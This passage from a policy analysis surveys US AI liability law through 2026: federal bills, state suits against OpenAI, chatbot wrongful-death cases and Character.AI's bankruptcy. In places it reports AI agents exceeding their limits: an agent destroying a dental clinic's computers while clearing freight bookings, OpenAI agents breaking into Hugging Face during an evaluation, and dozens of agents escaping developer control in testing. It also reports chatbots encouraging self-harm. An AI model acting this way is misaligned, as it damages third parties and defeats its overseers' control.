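In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted for an economic development bill with stricter AI rules than any state had adopted. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that outside experts would review the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least once every 120 days. These experts would judge for themselves how dangerous a model was, whereas auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework. The experts' findings would be public, but the state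 could not use them to stop a developer's work.

Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI wanted states to copy Illinois instead, and warned that frequent reviews would delay the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. When Ryan's article appeared on 20 August, the Massachusetts House and Governor Maura Healey had not yet agreed to the plan.

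## Congress passes neither liability nor immunity, 2023 to summer 2026

While states were passing safety laws, members of Congress introduced proposals to make AI companies easier to sue, to protect them from lawsuits, and to stop states from regulating them. By the end of summer 2026, none had become law. Nor had Congress required AI developers to test their models or disclose risks. The failure of federal liability bills is therefore weaker evidence of what legislators prefer than the failure of similar bills in the states.

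### Section 230 and the first liability bill

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for AI legislation that combined rules and liability. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI systems could sue. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not protect AI companies, and in June they had introduced a bill to do so.

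Section 230, part of a 1996 communications law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the person accused can sue the author but usually not Facebook. It is less clear whether the law protects a company that runs a chatbot, because the company's own model generates the answers. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers had questioned whether AI-generated works would qualify for that protection.

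The U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) would have removed Section 230 immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service using or providing generative AI. It would not have created new grounds for suing, so victims would still have had to prove negligence or another existing claim. It would probably have made no difference to the dental clinic whose forty computers an AI agent destroyed, because the clinic's claim concerns damage to its machines, not anything the agent published.

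But the bill's wording covered more than chatbots. If a social network used generative AI to translate a user's defamatory post, it might have lost its protection for that post. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the industry group Chamber of Progress joined a letter warning Senate leaders that the bill threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation.

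On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He argued that it would simply make AI companies "liable like any other company", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, so the bill was blocked without a vote to show how many senators supported it. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reports that Cruz also considered Section 230 too broad, but complained that no committee had examined the bill and warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation.

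### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a much more ambitious bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue their developers in federal court. Its broad definition of an AI system includes any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to support decisions, which might cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

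A claimant could win by proving that the developer carelessly designed the product, carelessly failed to provide adequate instructions or warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold or distributed it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. In the last case, the developer would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

To prove careless design, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill counts training data choices, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design. A developer could therefore not easily argue that its agent's ability to break into networks fell outside the design because nobody intended it.

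A claim over missing warnings would succeed only if the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn users about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

The strict liability claim is harder to predict because the bill doesn't explain what makes an AI system defective, a problem that Reed Smith lawyer Jamie Lanphear raises in a critique of the bill. If courts also required an alternative design for this claim, strict liability would add little to the claim for careless design.

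The bill would make defects easier to prove in two ways. One would let a court infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. Lanphear objects that nobody can say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, since its behaviour depends on its training, its safeguards and the user's prompt. This objection is good where a chatbot gives one user bad advice, but weaker in the clinic's case, because a properly working agent does not destroy a stranger's computers while clearing a backlog of freight bookings.

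A court would also have to treat a product as defective if it broke a safety law meant to prevent the risk. Under Europe's new Product Liability Directive, courts only presume a defect in that situation, and the manufacturer can disprove it. As in ordinary negligence law, a developer that had obeyed every safety law could still lose.

The bill covers kinds of harm that the European directive does not, including financial loss and damage to a person's reputation. If an AI agent lost a customer's savings, the customer could sue under the American bill but not under the directive.

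### Who could sue, and whom

The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue under the bill. This list omits companies, although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A dentist who owned the clinic personally could probably sue, but a clinic organised as a corporation apparently could not and would have to rely on state law. Even the dentist would probably have no strict liability claim if the agent had escaped during testing, as under existing product liability law.

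Businesses that use AI would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They could also be made to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The freight company could then owe damages for the clinic's computers, though it could try to recover the money from the developer. This rule would help victims who could not collect from the developer and give businesses a reason to buy from companies that can pay. It could also ruin a small business over a flaw in a model it had no way to inspect.

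The bill would void contract terms that waive a user's rights, rule out a particular court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, so a clause that forced customers into private arbitration would probably be unenforceable. The same rule would apply to contracts between developers and the businesses they supply. The bill would therefore remove much of the contractual protection that Andreessen Horowitz had cited when it opposed SB 1047.

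The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could adopt stronger protections. Developers would therefore face federal claims in addition to state ones, without getting the single national standard that many of them wanted from Congress. This gave them little reason to accept the bill as a compromise.

The bill would also apply to every suit filed after it became law, even if the harm had already happened. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could raise concerns about fairness and due process. Retroactive liability does little to deter harm, since a developer cannot go back and take more care. But it would matter to the parents who told a Senate hearing, shortly before Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill, that chatbots had harmed their children.

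The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve organisations that endorsed the bill. Most campaign for children's safety or for regulating technology. Another is the American Association for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers and would gain work from the bill. The list includes one AI company, Bria AI. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, thought the bill was most valuable for setting clear standards for developers, "moving beyond punishment after the fact".

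Lanphear, whose firm defends manufacturers, thought the bill was unlikely to pass as written. American product liability law has always been state law, and opponents blocked a federal version with a filibuster in the 1980s. Lanphear also criticised the bill for stating, before any court had found a company liable, that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' deaths.

Lanphear's forecast has held so far. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* records no votes on the bill, though two more senators, Peter Welch of Vermont and Angus King of Maine, became cosponsors on 18 March 2026. Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin and Hawley introduced it.

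### A shield for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed the RISE Act in June 2025, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how it designed and tested the system and tell professionals about its known limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

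Suppose a doctor asks an AI system what insulin dose to give a diabetic patient, follows its advice and injures her. The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, but if the developer had met the bill's conditions, she could not sue it for the system's mistake.

Lummis's approach would reward disclosure and place responsibility on the doctor, who knows the patient and can check the system's answer. But the shield depends on disclosing limitations, not fixing them, so a developer that admitted its system often miscalculated insulin doses could keep selling it without fear of patients' claims. Doctors might refuse to buy such a system, but only if they understood the warning and had a better alternative.

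Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act advanced past introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### The attempt to stop state laws

House Republicans tried a different way to protect AI companies. In May 2025, Broadband Breakfast reported, they put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes that the ban would have overridden every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replaced it with "essentially nothing".

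Under the exception for general laws, people could still have brought ordinary negligence and product liability claims. But a state could not have enforced a special liability law for AI, such as the strict liability bill that Rhode Island legislators were considering. The moratorium would have stopped new state AI liability laws along with state safety rules.

Senators failed to agree on a shorter ban, and on 1 July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because even Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass a moratorium, voted to remove it once the negotiations had collapsed. Republican leaders tried and failed to revive the idea in that year's defence bill.

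President Donald Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order called state laws "onerous" and promised a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by the National Law Review. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the order also asked for a legislative proposal for Congress.

The White House published its proposed framework on 20 March 2026. It recommended one national standard for AI while letting states enforce laws that protect children, consumers and public safety. According to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, the White House also warned Congress against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits, and opposed holding developers responsible when others misuse their tools.

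The White House's position on misuse would change existing law, under which developers can be liable for misuse they should have foreseen. If Congress followed it, the clinic might have no claim against a developer that carelessly let a criminal use its agent to break in. The clinic could still sue if the agent broke in on its own.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium, released a draft of her Trump America AI Act two days before the White House published its framework. The nearly 300-page bill, described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), would greatly expand liability. Its liability rules closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties,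 and could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

Blackburn's draft went further and would repeal Section 230 entirely after two years. It would also require developers of advanced AI to take part in federal evaluations, fine those that refused at least $1 million a day, and create a duty of care for chatbots. The draft combined new liability with new rules, as Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had in 2023.

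The draft would leave states' ordinary tort law in place, so victims could choose between federal and state claims. Its effect on other state laws is less certain. An earlier version would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, according to the National Law Review. Those laws include California's SB 53. Barnes & Thornburg expected many state laws on transparency and bias to survive under the March draft. The firm doubted whether Congress could build a majority for a package that also dealt with copyright, child safety and the cost of powering data centres.

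### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with a better chance of passing. Trahan wrote that she had decided to support a bill after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 does. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to hire federally licensed auditors. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

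The draft would create no new claims against developers and would leave existing ones in place. It expressly preserves remedies under state common law, including product liability claims, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

The draft's effect on new state liability laws written specifically for AI is less clear. It preserves state laws that apply at or after a model's release, so a state could probably impose strict liability for injuries caused by a model on the market, but it might not be able to do so for injuries caused by an agent that escaped during testing. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording, and to strike down laws that companies can obey only by changing how they develop models. A developer can satisfy a liability law by paying damages, but it could argue that the law's real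 purpose was to change how developers train their models.

The draft does give immunity to auditors. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the model's licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and only with "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct. An auditor that had followed the government's rules could not be liable.

This removes one of the few pressures on auditors to be strict. Developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Bullock argues that under the Illinois law, little besides the uncertain threat of tort suits would stop developers from hiring auditors that approve everything. The federal draft would instead rely on the government's power to revoke a careless auditor's licence. That might work better than lawsuits if the agency had enough staff and wanted to enforce the rules, but victims would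 lose their claims either way.

The draft also has a gap that ordinary tort law might fill. A developer that denied its auditor access could owe up to $1 million a day, but Bullock finds it unclear whether a developer would face any penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. In a negligence suit, an ignored warning would be strong evidence that the developer was careless. Victims might struggle to learn of the warning, however, because the draft exempts audit reports from public records requests. They would probably have to obtain the report through the court.

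Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Obernolte and Trahan narrowed its limits on state laws.

On 23 July they and four other members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would override new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve the states' authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

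| Proposal | Effect on claims against AI developers | Effect on state AI laws | Result by the end of summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Removes a possible defence | None | Blocked in the Senate |
| Moratorium (2025) | Keeps general tort law | Overrides most AI-specific laws for ten years | Removed by 99 votes to 1 |
| RISE Act (2025) | Blocks some claims when professionals use AI | Overrides claims that the shield covers | In committee |
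| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Adds federal product liability claims | Overrides only conflicting laws | In committee |
| White House framework (2026) | Recommends limits, especially for misuse by others | Recommends a national standard with exceptions | Recommendation only |
| Blackburn's draft (2026) | Adds federal claims and repeals Section 230 | Overrides some laws | Draft only |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Keeps existing claims but protects auditors | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Draft, partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act |

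### Federal safety rules stalled too

Congress passes only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, so any one bill's failure is weak evidence about why it failed. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same week, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

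Few of the bills that advanced would have required much of AI developers. Ten came from one House Science Committee session and dealt with matters such as research access, the workforce and energy standards for data centres, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). The committee voted 29 to 0 for one that would have the government write voluntary guidelines to help federal agencies prepare their data for training AI. Nobody had much reason to oppose this bill, but it still had to wait for another vote.

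The House had already passed at least six AI bills, according to Steptoe's tracker, which covers more than 100 bills but not every AI bill in Congress. They include a bill to help small businesses use AI and another requiring yearly assessments of how terrorists might exploit it. The KIDS Act, which the House passed on 29 June 2026, comes closer to regulating AI companies. Among other things, it would require chatbots to tell children they are not human. Only one bill on Steptoe's list, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, had become law. It criminalises publishing sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

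None of these bills would require frontier developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, though members had proposed such duties. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Like the AI LEAD Act, it had not become law by the end of the summer.

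The states are a better test than Congress of whether legislators prefer safety rules to liability. California, New York and Illinois passed safety rules for frontier developers without creating new damages claims against them, while Congress passed neither rules nor liability. A theory that explains only why liability bills fail, such as lobbying by companies that fear lawsuits, does not explain why Congress also failed to pass safety rules.

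The Senate has also passed versions of the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims of sexually explicit deepfakes a new right to sue the people who knowingly make or distribute them. The Senate votes came in July 2024 and January 2026, but the House had not passed the later version by summer 2026. The bill mainly targets people who harm someone deliberately, which makes it easier to support than one holding AI developers responsible for accidents.

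## Courts apply existing law to AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine were already suing when they and other parents told the Senate in September 2025 that chatbots had harmed their children. They relied on negligence, product liability and other law that predates chatbots. Garcia had filed her case in October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By late 2026, ten states and more than a dozen private claimants had sued OpenAI, and the company Garcia sued was bankrupt.

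### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters, many of which imitate fictional or famous people. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using it shortly after turning 14 in April 2023, and according to her complaint his mental health then declined severely. He killed himself in February 2024. Moments earlier, according to the complaint, he had told a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now" (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit*).

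Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the app. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists claims for product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She argued mainly that the company had designed its characters to pass as real people, even as lovers, and released them to teenagers despite knowing the dangers.

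On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

She did decide that the app could count as a product. Her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, allows product liability claims that arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This let Garcia proceed with such claims despite the usual American view that software is a service. The lack of an age check is plainly part of an app's design. Other features are harder to classify, because a chatbot's design determines what it writes. If a company trains a character to keep users talking,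 and the character begs a boy not to leave, a lawyer could attribute the harm to either a design defect or an expression.

The classification matters because the First Amendment protects speech. American courts have long rejected most suits that blame a book, film or game for a death, and the defendants wanted the same protection for chatbots. Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reports. But she left the defence open. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, according to an Associated Press report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website.

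The free speech organisation FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway gave the constitutional question only a cursory analysis. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the ruling wrong. The critics have a point about users' rights, since a person can learn from a chatbot's answer as from a book. Their argument is weaker against a claim that a company failed to check users' ages, because the company can add age checks without changing what its chatbot tells adults.

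Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim but let Garcia pursue the founders and Google as well as the company. Keeping Google in the case improved her chance of being paid, because Google could afford a judgment that would ruin a start-up.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling. A defendant in federal court usually has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions the settlements, but the companies did not publish the terms. Other developers therefore did not learn how much they might have to pay over a death or whether Conway's reasoning would survive an appeal. Her decision does not bind other judges, though plaintiffs can cite it.

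### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had given their son explicit instructions for suicide, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. The case extended the argument about chatbot design from Character.AI's companion app to a general assistant made by a frontier developer with far more money.

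OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last argument could help either side, because it shows that the safeguards often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected a user in danger and kept talking to him.

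Causation may be the hardest thing for the family to prove. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although they make exceptions. The parents also have to show that safer software would probably have changed what their son did. They have chat logs, which are a better record than most victims of AI would have, but the logs can't show what he would have done after a different answer.

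At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined Raine's case with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

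Under this procedure each claimant keeps a separate case, but one court handles the preparation for trial. A single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect every case. The procedure also lets families share the cost of experts and of searching OpenAI's internal records, which few could afford alone.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls could not have protected the three adults. In four of the eight, the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute.

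MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side. More people filed claims in October, including the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), published on 1 December, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

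### Verdicts on other software

None of these chatbot cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, but juries have ruled on other kinds of software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The driver had been reaching for his phone, and the jury assigned him most of the blame but held Tesla partly responsible. The verdict suggests that a user's carelessness will not always protect a developer from liability. It is less useful to the chatbot plaintiffs on free speech, because a car's failure to brake is not speech.

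The trials over social media addiction are a closer parallel. The young people suing in those cases blame features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback, rather than what other users post. Conway separated Character.AI's design from its content in much the same way. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in one of these suits, accepting that the design of an online service can injure someone.

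Chatbot plaintiffs can use this argument, but they face a different problem of proof. Endless scrolling works the same way for everyone, so researchers can study its effects across many users. A chatbot gives each person different answers, so a jury has to connect the developer's general choices to one conversation. But a chatbot company writes the software that produces the harmful words, whereas a social network can blame another user.

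### State attorneys general sue OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, 2026). Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order requiring it to change its behaviour.

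On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. The eight states coordinated their actions and hired the same lawyers but filed in separate state courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, especially for children. The states cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and the collection of children's data. OpenAI said in a statement that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

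These claims avoid the hardest part of the Raines' case, which is proving that the product caused a particular death. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by proving that a company misled the public. But the penalties usually go to the state rather than to victims. A company can also reduce this kind of liability by promising less, without making its product safer, much as a developer under SB 53 can protect itself by writing a weak safety framework.

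Bernard and Hendrix see a strong resemblance to the states' claims against Meta, which Meta settled in August 2026. The settlement gave attorneys general a tested set of arguments and a reason to think that a large technology company would rather settle than go to trial, though it is not a precedent on chatbots.

California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, is mainly about AI agents. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer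 hacking spree*, 2026).

Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a right that the public shares. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta considers OpenAI itself a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public.

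California asks for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one for each of a million Californians OpenAI had misled, the total would be $5 billion. The court order Bonta wants could matter more than either penalty. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would work much like a safety regulation, except that a judge would write it after hearing evidence about one company.

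OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. This is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a poor defence. Even in negligence law, following common practice does not always protect a company, because a whole industry can be careless.

### A suit to stop development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings by the companies' own executives that the technology could destroy humanity.

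The nonprofits seek an injunction but no damages. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The suit therefore asks a court for an ex ante rule stricter than any legislature has adopted. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models but let developers keep building new ones.

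The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Since 2004 a private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's courts have accepted that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing it spent resources responding to the practice, which may be the nonprofits' best route. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing a dangerous technology is unlawful even though the legislature, in SB 53, regulated it without forbidding it. The executives' warnings prove that the companies knew of the risk, but they do not establish that developing the technology is unlawful. California's suit has a better chance because it concerns an attack that happened and allegedly false statements about safety.

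### What companies changed after being sued

Companies have changed their products soon after suits, but often under pressure from several directions. Sometimes the dates rule out a cause.

| Change | Date | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces protections for minors and warnings about long sessions | 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues the same day |
| OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT | 2 September 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to chatbot companies on 25 August; the Raines sue on 26 August |
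| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for minors | 29 October 2025 | Conway's ruling in May; a federal inquiry in September; SB 243 signed on 13 October |
| OpenAI announces stricter isolation of agents under test | 26 August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face in July |

Character.AI made its first changes before there was any law on companion chatbots. Garcia's suit and the press reports about it appeared at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. The company is unlikely to have designed the changes in a day, but it may have known for some time that a suit was coming.

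The Raines' suit is more likely to have influenced OpenAI, which announced parental controls a week later and released them at the end of September. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned the company in a letter about young people's deaths, as MLex (2025) reports. The letter came after the announcement, so it could not have prompted it. But the attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep its promise. Publicity, much of it about the suit, also mattered.

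The lawsuits' effect on Character.AI's decision to exclude minors from open-ended chats may have been largely indirect. The company acted a year after Garcia sued and 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, so the dates are weaker evidence that the lawsuits caused the decision. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and California legislators were considering stricter rules. Kelley Drye (2025) quotes a bill that called unprotected companion chatbots for children a "reckless social experiment". The lawsuits had contributed to this political pressure, since Garcia campaigned for legislation while her case continued.

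OpenAI announced measures to isolate its agents better before Bonta opened his investigation, so California's suit cannot have caused them. The measures could still reflect a fear of being sued, but OpenAI would probably have tightened its tests anyway after an embarrassing attack on another company.

The clearest direct effect of a suit is also the narrowest, a court order covering one user's account. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing. OpenAI had already suspended the account, but now needed the court's permission to restore it.

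### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that, according to the company's own filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing power, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing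 $8 million to $9 million a month.

After an auction on 1 December, Character.ai chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new firm backed by the investment company Octave Advisors, to buy its platform. The bid was worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

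People with unpaid claims can expect little from this money. At August's rate of loss, running the platform from the filing until the planned sale at the end of December would alone cost more than $20 million. Under bankruptcy law, lenders with collateral, the lawyers and advisers running the case, and some wages and taxes are paid before ordinary creditors. An injured user normally ranks with the ordinary creditors, who share what is left in proportion to what they are owed. If $15 million were left for debts of $150 million, a family with a valid $5 million claim would get $500,000, or 10%. The real percentage will depend on debts the court has yet to settle.

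Claimants also could not expect to recover the rest from the new owner. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that it sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the buyer's opening offer took on only specified liabilities. If the court approves those terms, the app can continue without most of the debts from its earlier conduct, though the buyer will be liable for harm the app causes in future.

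Claimants may recover more from insurers or other defendants than from Character Technologies. The company's bankruptcy generally pauses suits against it but does not by itself protect Google, which reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the start-up's technology and hire its founders. Much of that money went to the start-up's investors years before the bankruptcy. Conway's decision to keep Google in Garcia's case may therefore help later victims more than her ruling on the app itself.

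The state attorneys general had more influence on the sale than injured users did. Forty-two of them moved to block it because the data included children's intimate conversations. They estimated that 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors, Harrison Dupré reports. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer does not get the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Claims that courts have yet to decide

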